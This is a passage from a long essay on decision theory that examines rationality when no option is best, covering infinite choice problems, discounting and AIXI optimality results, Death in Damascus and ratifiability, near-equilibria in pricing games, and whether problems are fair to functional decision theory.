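| Eve takes every piece | Rational every time | No verdict, because no policy is best |
| Eve takes a million pieces and refuses the rest | Irrational whenever she refuses | No verdict |
| Fred always says "0" | Rational every time | Irrational, because always saying "1" would win |

Neither way of applying restriction gives good verdicts on both Eve and Fred. If we apply it to single choices, we must condemn the Eve who stays in the Garden and approve of the one who gets herself expelled. If we apply it to whole policies, we can rightly criticise Fred, but we can't criticise Eve for taking everything. The near-best standard does better when we apply it to whole policies, because it requires Eve to take a large but finite number of pieces and Fred to win.

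Arntzenius and colleagues would judge each choice on its own. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, so a rule about whole sequences could not motivate anyone. They also argue that an agent whose every choice is rational is beyond criticism. They think Fred was irrational not to form an intention to say "1" if forming it could have made him more likely to win, but that otherwise he made no irrational decision. They call a ban on infinite problems a "craven line of retreat" and would accept one only as a last resort.

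Judging each choice separately fits the way people make decisions, but it makes the verdict on Eve depend on when Satan asks for hers. She may take any large finite number of pieces if he asks for all her decisions at once, but she must take every piece if he asks for them one by one, even though the possible outcomes are the same.

### The waiting problem

Mathematicians who study sequential choice usually compare whole policies. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of:

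- a set of states the agent can be in;
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; and
- the reward for each action.

The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The value of a policy in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows that policy from then on. The optimal value of a state is the supremum of the values of all policies in that state. A policy is optimal if it attains the optimal value in every state. A state can have an optimal value even if no policy attains it.

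Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which an agent can either stop at step n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, or wait. If it never stops, it receives nothing. The reward for stopping is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, so there is no optimal policy.

In this waiting problem, the optimal value of waiting is 1 at every step, because the agent can still get as close to 1 as it likes by stopping later. Stopping now always yields less than 1, so an agent that always chooses the action with the higher optimal value waits at every step and receives nothing. The optimal value of waiting is based on what the agent could get by stopping later, even though this agent never stops.

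Near-best policies do exist. If falling short by 0.01 is acceptable, the agent can plan to stop at step 100 or any later step. But it shouldn't keep waiting merely because some near-best policy involves waiting, since that is true at every step, just as taking another piece is always part of some near-best strategy for Eve. A safer rule is to stop as soon as the value of stopping is within 0.01 of the optimal value, which happens at step 100.

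### Making later rewards count for less

A common way to guarantee an optimal policy is discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. For example, the agent might multiply a reward at step n by 0.9ⁿ.

| Stop at step | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.486 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.314 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |

Stopping at step 4 is now optimal, with a value of about 0.49. Waiting forever is still worth nothing, but there is no longer a jump, because the value of stopping also falls towards zero as the stopping step gets later.

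Discounting solves the problem by changing the goal. The original agent did not mind waiting, and by stopping at step 4 it gets 0.75 when it could have had 0.99. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the loss. If the factor is γ, stopping at step n + 1 is worth γn²/(n² − 1) times as much as stopping at step n, so waiting another step is worthwhile only while n² is less than 1/(1 − γ). With a factor of 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are equally good. With a factor of 0.999, the best step is 32, which gives a reward of about 0.97. But for an agent that doesn't mind waiting, choosing the factor is itself a decision problem with no optimal solution, because some factor closer to 1 always brings a larger reward.

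Sometimes discounting accurately describes the agent's situation. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) notes that a discount factor of γ can represent a probability of 1 − γ that the agent will die at each step. An agent with a 1 in 10 chance of dying at each step should discount by a factor of 0.9 even if it is perfectly patient, and for this agent step 4 really is the best time to stop.

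Discounting by a constant factor works here, but some other ways of limiting an agent's concern for the future do not. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. In a problem like this one, it can take ½ now or ⅔ at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it can take ⅔ or wait for ¾, so it waits again. The agent has an optimal plan at every step, but it never carries one out and never receives anything. If the last step were fixed, the agent would have to stop waiting by then. It keeps waiting because the period it cares about moves forward with it.

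### Blackwell's results

In 1965 the statistician David Blackwell proved that a discounted problem with bounded rewards has an optimal policy if there are finitely many actions. If there are infinitely many actions that can be listed as 1, 2, 3 and so on, there may be no optimal policy, but for every positive ε there is a policy that no other policy beats by more than ε.

Suppose an agent names a number below 100 in every round, using as many decimal places as it likes, and receives that much, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per round. The weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9, so the supremum is 900. No policy reaches it, but naming 99.9 every time brings 899.1. Small shortfalls add up to only a small loss here. If each number falls short of 100 by at most 0.1, the total falls short of 900 by at most 0.9. But in the undiscounted waiting problem, an agent can lose everything without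 ever choosing an action whose optimal value is lower than that of the alternative.

Blackwell had also shown, in 1962, that if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. This weakens the complaint that the choice of factor is arbitrary. If the agent in the waiting problem had to stop by step 100, stopping at that step would be best for every factor between about 0.9999 and 1. Without a last step, the best time to stop keeps moving later as the factor approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal for every factor close to 1.

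Blackwell's theorems thus restrict the class of problems when there are finitely many actions and weaken the standard of optimality when there are infinitely many. Neither of his 1965 results covers agents that care about the distant future as much as the present.

### An agent that knows nothing about its environment

The agents so far know exactly what problem they face. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that has to learn this. AIXI is idealised, and no computer could run it. At each step it acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates these weights as evidence comes in. It always follows a policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

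AIXI is well defined only if some policy has the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, guarantee this by assuming that each reward is between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and possible observations, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Two policies that agree for the first k steps then differ in value by at most the share of the total weight after step k. With a discount factor of 0.9, that share is about 0.5% after 50 steps. Value is therefore a continuous function of the policy. The set of policies is compact because the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations at each step, so an optimal policy must exist.

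Hutter's theory therefore keeps the strict ideal and restricts the problems. Wyeth and Hutter have recently loosened the restriction. Their version of AIXI can have any continuous utility function, whether or not it is a sum of discounted rewards. "Continuous" means that the more of an agent's history is fixed, the less the rest of it can change the utility. The waiting problem fails this condition because after a million steps of waiting, the agent may still end up with almost 1 or with nothing. Fred's game fails it too, because no finite number of answers settles whether he wins. Fred has an optimal policy, so the condition excludes some problems that have one.

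Even where AIXI has an optimal policy, it is optimal only in a limited sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the weights that AIXI starts with. Those weights depend on the programming language used to measure how short a program is, and Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any rule.

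For example, suppose AIXI starts out nearly convinced that if it ever does anything but sit still, it will receive a reward of 0 forever. Sitting still is then its only optimal action, as long as it expects to get more than, say, 0.01 by doing so. It never tries anything else, so it never finds out that its belief is false. Restricting the problems guarantees that AIXI has an optimal policy, but not that the policy is sensible.

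Leike and Hutter also consider a weaker ideal that doesn't depend on the starting weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is the earlier ranking of agents, applied across environments instead of problems. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal if we include all the environments a computer could simulate, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes anything else.

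Near-best policies are useful here even though an optimal one exists. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike proves that an agent that knows its environment has a computable near-best policy if the environment never ends and a computer can calculate its probabilities and the discount weights. He proves only that an exactly optimal policy is computable in the limit. This means a computer can make a series of guesses that eventually stop changing, but nobody may be able to tell when they have stopped. If two actions have exactly equal values, a computer may never establish that neither is better, however precisely it calculates them. An agent that accepts a small shortfall can choose either action once it has calculated that their values are close enough. For AIXI itself, even near-best policies are computable only in the limit.

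### Learning to act optimally

An agent that doesn't know its environment can't be expected to act optimally at once, but it might learn to. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define two standards for such learning. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the value of its policy and the optimal value shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all its steps so far shrinks to zero.

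Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. Each has an optimal policy because the agents discount their rewards, so restricting rationality to problems with an optimal solution would exclude none of them. Yet they prove that, for any computable discount weights, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that no agent's discounted future reward eventually approaches the best achievable in every one of these environments.

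The proof uses an agent with two actions, up and down. Suppose up always gives a reward of ½, down always gives 0, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. To be strongly optimal here, the agent must eventually stop playing down three times in a row, since each such run noticeably reduces its value. Let T be a step after which it never plays down three times in a row.

Now suppose the environment is the same except that if the agent plays down three times in a row after step T, the third down and every later one give a reward of 1. The agent never does this, so it can't tell the two environments apart and keeps receiving ½. If it played down from now on, it would get nothing for two steps and 1 at every later step. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, this has a value of 0.81, so the agent stays well below the optimum forever.

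Weak asymptotic optimality allows the agent to keep exploring, as long as it explores less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that achieves it when the discount factor is constant. The agent keeps a list of possible environments and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step n it also has a 1 in n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. It explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps, but it never stops exploring. It can make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero.

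No computable policy meets even this weaker ideal, because someone could write a program that predicts each of the agent's actions and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. If the agent is far-sighted enough, no policy meets it, computable or not. Lattimore and Hutter's example uses discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, so that at step t half the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t. A reward might then be worth having even if it appears only after a run of downs as long as the agent's life so far. The agent would have to keep trying such runs, which would always take up a substantial share of its time.

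AIXI isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it was, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it eventually stops exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but says it may never learn to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen.

A later result shows that some agents can achieve the stronger ideal. *Strong Asymptotic Optimality in General Environments* (2019) presents an algorithm whose value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. This is consistent with the proof about up and down, which assumes that the agent's history determines its next action. An agent that instead plays down at random, with a probability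 that shrinks very slowly towards zero, will eventually play down three times in a row and discover the reward, even though it expects to lose almost nothing by exploring at any late step.

Both the strong and the weak ideal compare an agent only with the best it could do from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can therefore satisfy either ideal after blundering into an inescapable "hell", because no policy would do better from there. Eve would count as optimal once she was making the best of life outside the Garden, even if her own greed had got her expelled.

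## What if choosing an option changes what is best?

In the number-choosing game, 8 is better than 7 whichever number the player expects to name. In some other problems, an option's expected utility depends on whether the agent expects to choose it. Even with only two options, the agent may then find that whenever it settles on one, the other would be better.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been there.

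You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted your choice and will be waiting in that city. He predicts very well, but nothing you do now can change where he waits. Suppose dying has a utility of −10 and surviving has a utility of 0. If you are sure you will go to Aleppo, you should also be sure Death will be there, so going is worth −10 and staying is worth 0. If you are sure you will stay, these values are reversed.

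An option is ratifiable if, once the agent updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it would choose that option, no other option has a higher expected utility (Spencer 2019, *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*). Neither city is ratifiable. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) adds that neither city is dominant, since which one is better depends on where Death is.

This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would cause and so treats Death's location as fixed. Evidential decision theory judges an option by what the agent should expect after learning that it chose that option. By that measure, both cities are worth −10, so both are optimal. A definition of rationality that applies only to problems with an optimal option must therefore specify how to evaluate options before we can tell whether it covers Death in Damascus.

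Even causal decision theorists can say that at any moment, some option is best. If p is your probability of going to Aleppo, going is worth −10p and staying is worth −10(1 − p). Staying is better when p is above ½, and going is better when p is below ½. On one version of the theory, only options with the highest expected utility at the time are permissible. But then if you are confident that you will go to Aleppo, you are not permitted to go, and if you change your mind, you are not permitted to stay in Damascus. Theorists who require a ratifiable option want a choice that you can make without immediately having a reason to make the other one.

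### Staying undecided

When p is exactly ½, both cities are worth −5. In Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, this is a stable state of indecision. Being undecided is worth the average of the options' values, which is also −5 here, so you would gain nothing by settling on either city. In these models, every decision problem provably has either a ratifiable option or a stable state of indecision.

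Schwarz (2021), in *Decision problems without equilibria*, objects that if you stay undecided, you still end up in one of the cities. He thinks of indecision as a state of mind that leads to one act or another as if by chance. If Death can foresee the result, staying undecided means certain death and is worth −10. But you don't know which city you will end up in, so you think Death is equally likely to be in either. Deciding on one city then seems to offer an even chance of survival, so indecision isn't stable either.

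Schwarz makes the problem more vivid by supposing that Death predicts firm decisions with only 60% accuracy but always foresees where undecided people will end up.

| What you do | Your chance of survival | The chance another choice seems to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on Aleppo | 40% | 60%, in Damascus |
| Decide on Damascus | 40% | 60%, in Aleppo |
| Stay undecided | 0% | 50%, by deciding on either city |

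Whatever you do, another option looks better. But the three rows are not equally bad, because a firm decision gives you some chance of survival and indecision gives you none.

### Four responses

Schwarz isn't sure what you should do, but he lists four answers a theorist might give. One is that everything is forbidden, so you face a rational dilemma. This is the strict standard again, and it has the same weakness as in the number-choosing game. It forbids both a firm decision and indecision, although one of them is certain to kill you.

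A theorist could instead require ratifiability only in problems that have an equilibrium, meaning a ratifiable option or a stable state of indecision. In other problems, decision theory would neither forbid nor permit any option. Schwarz resists this because he wants decision theory to provide "an instruction for building an ideal agent", which should connect the agent's beliefs and desires to its behaviour in as many cases as possible. An agent built from the restricted instruction will still do something when it meets Death, so its builder has to decide what it will do.

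A defender of the restriction could say that choosing the rule is an engineering matter for the builder, outside the theory of rationality. But the builder wants to know which rule would best serve the agent's goals, given its beliefs, and decision theory is supposed to answer that question.

Schwarz also suggests that the norms of rationality may be indeterminate here, so that going to Aleppo is neither determinately permitted nor determinately forbidden. This could be more informative than giving no verdict. For example, if every reasonable way of making the norms precise ruled out indecision, then indecision would be determinately forbidden, even though it would be indeterminate whether going to each city is permitted. Schwarz does not develop the idea, which would require saying which ways of making the norms precise are reasonable.

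The last response is to add a backup rule for problems with no equilibrium. Schwarz is tempted to say that you should make a firm decision, and that it doesn't matter which city you choose. Once you have chosen, the other city will look better, but you know that it would have looked worse if you had chosen it, so this is no reason to prefer either city.

### Backup rules

Spencer discusses a problem in which such a rule gives a definite answer. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate you has divided $100 between the boxes. If he predicted you would take one box, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted you would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

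Whatever you believe about his prediction, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. The envelope therefore never has the highest expected utility under causal decision theory, and no option is ratifiable. But people who take a box nearly always get nothing, while those who take the envelope get $40. Spencer thinks rationality requires you to take the envelope.

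A view called V-ratificationism gives this result. "V" stands for the evidential value of an option, which is the utility you should expect if you learn that you have chosen it. On this view, you choose the ratifiable option with the highest V, or the option with the highest V overall if none is ratifiable. The envelope has a V of 40, and each box has a V near 0. In Schwarz's problem, the view favours a firm decision on either city (V of −6) over indecision (V of −10).

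The rule can go badly wrong when an option is ratifiable. In another of Schwarz's cases, you can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which you will choose. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will wait in that city and involve you in a mildly unpleasant orgy if you go there. If he predicted Homs, he will release a deadly gas in Aleppo and Damascus. In Homs, another god will torture you whatever Dionysos predicted.

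| Your choice | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is ratifiable because, if you choose it, Dionysos has probably predicted this, and being tortured (−20) is then better than being gassed (−25). Neither Aleppo nor Damascus is ratifiable, so according to V-ratificationism you should go to Homs and be tortured, even though someone who goes to either of the other cities will very probably lose no more than 1.

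Schwarz can see how to defend going to Homs by saying that Dionysos has already prepared the gas because he knows you are rational, and that you are only making the best of it. But Schwarz also considers treating "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option. If you are going to one of those two cities, their average expected utility is about −0.5, compared with −10 for Homs. The pair is therefore ratifiable even though neither member is. On this approach, you would first choose the best ratifiable group of options, then pick any member of it if nothing within the group is stable.

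A commenter whom Schwarz addresses as Dmitri prefers to compare how much difference each choice would make. If you chose Aleppo, you would think you had done 9 better than by going to Homs. If you chose Homs, you would think you had done only 5 better than by going elsewhere, so Dmitri thinks you should choose Aleppo or Damascus. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, going to Homs would seem to gain you 10, and Dmitri would then choose Homs. That is hard to accept, because the change matters only if you go to Aleppo or Damascus when Dionysos has predicted Homs, and he probably won't have predicted Homs if you go to either.

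These cases create a difficulty for anyone who defines rationality only for problems with a ratifiable option. The definition doesn't cover the envelope case, where there seems to be a sensible choice, but it does cover Dionysos, where the only choice it allows seems terrible.

They also bear on alpha, the principle that an option acceptable on a large menu is acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. In Spencer's example, you point to a white or a black box with either hand and receive its contents. A predictor has put $100 in the box he thinks you won't point to and nothing in the other. Using your right hand earns an extra $5, but he predicts which box you'll point to with 90% accuracy if you use your right hand and only 50% if you use your left. You can therefore expect $15 with your right hand and $50 with your left, and Spencer thinks you should use your left. But if you can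 point only to the white box, your right hand gets you $5 more whatever the box contains, so you should use it. If he is right, pointing left-handed at the white box is acceptable only on the larger menu, which violates alpha.

A theorist could defend alpha by excluding the four-option problem, because none of its options is ratifiable. But the theorist would then have no advice for someone choosing between an expected $15 and an expected $50.

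### An equilibrium in beliefs

Dmitri denied that Schwarz had found a problem without an equilibrium. If an equilibrium is a set of probabilities for your own choices, under which you have no reason to favour any option you might take over another, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. With two cities, for example, the advantage of going to Aleppo falls steadily from 10 to −10 as your probability of going there rises from 0 to 1, so at some point it must be zero.

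Dmitri adds indecision as a third option, worth −10 wherever Death is. The equilibrium then gives indecision a probability of 0 and each city a probability of ½. Every problem with finitely many options has an equilibrium in this sense, so defining rationality only for problems with an equilibrium would exclude none of them, though it would still exclude the number-choosing game.

But giving each city a probability of ½ seems to be the same as being undecided. The theory would then require you to be undecided while giving indecision a probability of 0. Dmitri concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but replies that deliberation can still end in indecision, so a theory that recommends indecision must take its drawbacks into account.

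In his post, Schwarz supposes that Death's sister is watching and will kill you at once if you finish deliberating without knowing where you will go. Learning that probabilities of ½ are in equilibrium doesn't help you then. Schwarz seems to be right, because the difficulty was about what to do, and a pair of probabilities doesn't settle which city to go to.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, criticise such equilibria on different grounds. In their version, Death never errs, surviving is worth $1,000,000 to you, and going to Aleppo costs $1,000. They think you should obviously stay, since you will die anyway and can at least save the $1,000. Under their theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer and every accurate prediction of that answer changed too. Staying is optimal by this standard.

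A causal decision theorist who deliberates to an equilibrium gives staying a probability of 50.05%, at which both choices seem to be worth $499,500. Suppose someone offers to sell them, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give a real 50% chance of survival. But half the tosses would lead to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, so using the coin is also worth $499,500 before subtracting its price. Since the coin seems no better than choosing directly, the causal decision theorist won't pay $1 for it, and dies. Reaching an equilibrium in beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible choice.

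### Undercutting a rival

Even without a supernatural predictor, other people can make an agent's best option depend on what the agent expects. Suppose you and a rival sell the same product to a customer who will buy one unit from whoever is cheaper, or choose at random if your prices are equal. Your cost is 4 and your rival charges 10.

| Your price | Your expected profit |
|---|---|
| 10.50 | 0 |
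| 10 | 3 |
| 9.90 | 5.90 |
| 9.99 | 5.99 |
| 9.999 | 5.999 |

Any price below 10 wins the customer, and your profit can get as close to 6 as you like without reaching it. If prices are continuous, you therefore have no best reply, meaning no option that is best given what the other player does. If prices must be in whole cents, the best reply is 9.99, and if the shop can charge tenths of a cent, it is 9.999. Nobody running a shop would care about the difference between these prices.

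The problem can also go away if you are unsure what your rival will charge. Suppose you think your rival is equally likely to charge any price between 4 and 10. A price of x within that range wins the customer with probability (10 − x)/6, so your expected profit is (x − 4)(10 − x)/6. This is greatest at a price of 7, where it is 1.50. Your uncertainty has removed the sudden jump in profit at the rival's price.

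If the rival's cost is also 4, the game has an equilibrium even with continuous prices. When both of you charge 4, neither makes a profit, but a higher price would lose the customer and a lower one would lose money, so each price is a best reply to the other. A rival's price of 5 or 10 still has no best reply, but an equilibrium requires best replies only to the choices made in it.

### What if all players are rational?

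Economists often assume that all players are rational, that they all know this, that they all know that they know it, and so on. If rationality requires a best reply, a seller in the pricing game who is certain that the rival will charge 10 cannot be rational, because the seller has no best reply. The assumption that all players are rational then has the odd implication that no seller is ever certain the rival will charge 10, even after seeing that price in the rival's window.

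The assumption normally lets theorists narrow down what players will do. They remove every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponents do, then repeat the process with what remains. *Iterated Strict Dominance in General Games* (Chen, Long and Luo, 2007) applies this to a one-player game in which the player names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that much. As in the game of naming a number below 100, every number is worse than some higher one, so all of them are removed.

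That result depends on how the theorist removes strategies. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi, 2025) compares two procedures. In the nested procedure, the theorist may remove a strategy only if a better one is still in play. The theorist could remove every number above ½ and then every number below it, leaving only ½, which stays because every number that beat it is gone. The same procedure could leave any other number instead. In the universal procedure, the theorist can remove a strategy even if every better one is already gone, so ½ is removed too.

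The universal procedure seems right, because a player can still name 0.6 after a theorist has crossed it off a list. It also gives the same result whatever order the theorist works in. Crescenzi notes that it leaves exactly the strategies compatible with common knowledge that nobody plays a dominated strategy. When it leaves nothing, the players cannot all be rational in this sense. A theorist who assumes that they are can derive any prediction, because the assumption is impossible.

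Dufwenberg and Stegeman (2002), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Maximal Reductions Under Iterated Strict Dominance*, had shown that the nested procedure can produce equilibria that the original game did not have, such as the lone ½. They proved that this cannot happen if best replies are well defined. If the strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, the procedure also leads to a single, nonempty result. These are the conditions of the extreme value theorem, applied to every player.

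Even when players always have a best reply, it can be hard to say what rational players will do. In a simplified version of an example from Chen and colleagues, you and an opponent each name a whole number from 0 upwards, say "infinity", or stay out. Staying out pays 1. Naming a number pays 2 if the opponent names a smaller number, and saying "infinity" pays 2 if the opponent names any number. Otherwise, these two choices pay nothing. You always have a best reply. It is "infinity" if you think your opponent will probably name a number, and staying out if not.

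Naming 0 can never win, so a rational player won't do it. If nobody names 0, naming 1 can't win either, and the same reasoning rules out every number in turn. After any finite number of rounds, some numbers remain, so "infinity" might still win. It can't win once infinitely many rounds have removed every number, but removing it takes one further round. According to Chen and colleagues, Barton Lipman showed in 1994 that an ordinary infinite sequence of rounds may therefore not capture everything that follows from common knowledge of rationality. Theorists have to keep removing strategies until no more can be ruled out.

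The conditional version of restriction would make the assumption consistent, but it would also allow a seller who knows that the rival charges 10 to charge a million and sell nothing, so the theorist could predict almost nothing.

### Nearly the best reply

The economist Roy Radner used a weaker standard. In a near-equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, every player gets within ε of the most they could get, given what the others do. If ε is 0.01, a seller facing a price of 10 may charge any price below 10 that is at least 9.99. This gives the seller a reasonable choice whether or not prices can include tenths of a cent. One could also justify the value of ε by the seller's cost of working out and posting a better price.

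In a single round between two sellers, the standard makes little difference to the outcome. If both charge the same price q, each expects a profit of (q − 4)/2 and could get almost q − 4 by charging slightly less. The gain from undercutting stays within 0.01 only if q is at most 4.02, so competition still leaves them with almost no profit.

When the sellers meet many times, small shortfalls can have much larger effects. Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* studies firms that are satisfied with nearly optimal responses. His firms choose how much to produce, but the pricing game can show the same effect. Suppose there are 300 rounds and no customer will pay more than 10. Both sellers plan to charge 10 until somebody undercuts, and 4 from then on.

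A seller who follows this plan expects 3 a round. Undercutting in the last round would gain just under 3, which is less than 0.01 a round when averaged over all 300. Undercutting earlier gains nothing overall, because it costs the seller 3 in every later round. Charging 10 throughout is therefore a near-equilibrium. Sellers who insisted on exact best replies could not sustain this price. They would have nothing to lose by undercutting in the last round, so they would compete the price down to 4 there. They would then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

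*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) defines a stricter standard, under which a player must be within ε of a best response at every point, judged from that point on. A seller who charges 10 in round 300 gives up almost 3 in the only round left, so the plan fails. As with Eve and the apple, the result of applying the near-best standard depends on whether it is applied to whole policies or to single choices. But here the standard is more lenient when applied to the whole policy, and that leniency lets the sellers make money at their customers' expense.

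### Fair problems

Some theorists would restrict rationality differently, by leaving out problems that are unfair to particular agents. In Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class*, a class of problems is fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on how they reason. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y, but unfair to pay $10 only to those who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet.

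Yudkowsky and Soares need this distinction because they judge decision theories by how much utility their followers get. They grant that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could pay a million dollars to people who follow a rival theory. But they hope that one theory will match or beat every rival in fair problems, and they had not found a fair problem in which functional decision theory loses.

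Death in Damascus counts as fair in its original form, because Death cares only about where you will be. Schwarz's harder version is less clearly fair. Two people who end up in Aleppo have different chances of survival if one decided to go and the other got there while still undecided. That makes the problem unfair, unless we count staying undecided as a policy of its own. Excluding unfair problems might therefore rule out the harder version, but not the original.

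Even in a fair problem, it may be unclear who has done better. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who demands $1,000 not to release information that would cost you $1,000,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. People who always refuse then lose $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for those who always pay, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, and the theory would recommend paying.

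In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better, losing $1,000 while the others lose $1 million. The problem is fair on either comparison, so we can't use fairness to choose between them. Schwarz allows that an engineer designing an agent for its whole life might care how often people will blackmail it. But he points out that the engineer would be wise not to choose functional decision theory if someone was out to punish its followers.

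Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following that theory meant having no children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so following the theory means having children, and he has a worse life than a causal decision theorist would. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the problem isn't fair in their sense, because his existence depends on his father's behaviour, not his own, but then much of their claim depends on how they define fairness.

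Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet draw the line between fair and unfair problems exactly. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, a follower of functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others might win. Taken literally, their definition makes this problem fair, because the payoff depends only on what each player does. But if it is fair, then no agent whose actions someone can predict does best on all fair problems, because the same setup works against any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem intuitively unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result with how Carl, a causal decision theorist, does when he has to act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. But they don't have a general method for adapting problems to each agent in this way.

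### Is every agent beaten somewhere?

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* tries to show, without using an obviously rigged problem, that every agent does worse than some other agent on some problem. "LDT" is logical decision theory, a family that includes functional decision theory. In its example, two players each name a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise neither gets anything. One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it.

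Take any agent, X. If X always names 1 against the $9 rock, the rock gets $9 whenever it plays X. When X plays a copy of itself, the two expect equal amounts that add up to at most $10, so X gets at most $5 on average. The rock therefore does better against X than X does. If X instead sometimes names more than 1 against the $9 rock, it gets nothing on those occasions and averages less than $1. A rock marked "$1" would always get $1 against the $9 rock, so it would do better than X.

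Some readers suggested that a good agent would give in to the rock only sometimes. If X names 1 with a probability just below 5/9, the $9 rock gets slightly less than $5 on average, so nobody gains by sending a rock in their place. This is a sensible policy against people who might send one. But X then averages less than 56 cents against the rock, so the second half of the argument still applies.

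The argument is stronger for the $9 rock than for X. The game against the rock is plainly fair, because the rock's number is fixed and anyone who names 1 gets $1. An agent that refuses to name 1 has passed up the best option, perhaps for good reasons to do with its reputation. The game against X is less clearly fair. One commenter objected that X might give in to a real rock but not to someone who had decided to imitate one, in which case the payoff depends on how the player came to name 9.

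The post's author replied that if playing against a follower of logical decision theory is unfair, such agents should not count as fair either. It would be strange to praise a theory for its results in fair problems if meeting another of its followers did not count as a fair problem. But there are two ways to describe that meeting. If the problem is "play against X", the rock gets $9 and X gets at most $5, but if it is "play against a copy of yourself", the rock gets nothing and X may well get $5. Yudkowsky and Soares raised this difficulty about Fiona and Carl, and the argument about rocks doesn't resolve it.

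Excluding unfair problems also has a drawback, because real agents do respond to how others reason. One commenter mentioned FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two programs might both be willing to cooperate with FairBot, but if it can follow the reasoning of only one well enough to prove this, it will cooperate only with that one. An agent that expects to deal with programs like FairBot therefore has good reason to be easy to understand, and a theory limited to fair problems would leave that reason out.

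The argument about rocks has the same conclusion as casebash's comparative argument, but it doesn't depend on the lack of a best option. Against the $9 rock, the best option is to name $1. Against an agent that always gives in to rocks, the best result comes from being a rock that names $9. No agent gets the best result in both cases. Restricting rationality to fair problems therefore excludes different cases than restricting it to problems with an optimal option.

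| Problem | Does it have an optimal option? | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a number up to a million | Yes | Yes |
| Name any finite number | No | Yes |
| Receive $100 unless you follow logical decision theory | Yes, because all your options tie | No |
| Name any finite number, but receive nothing if you follow logical decision theory | Only for those who follow it | No |

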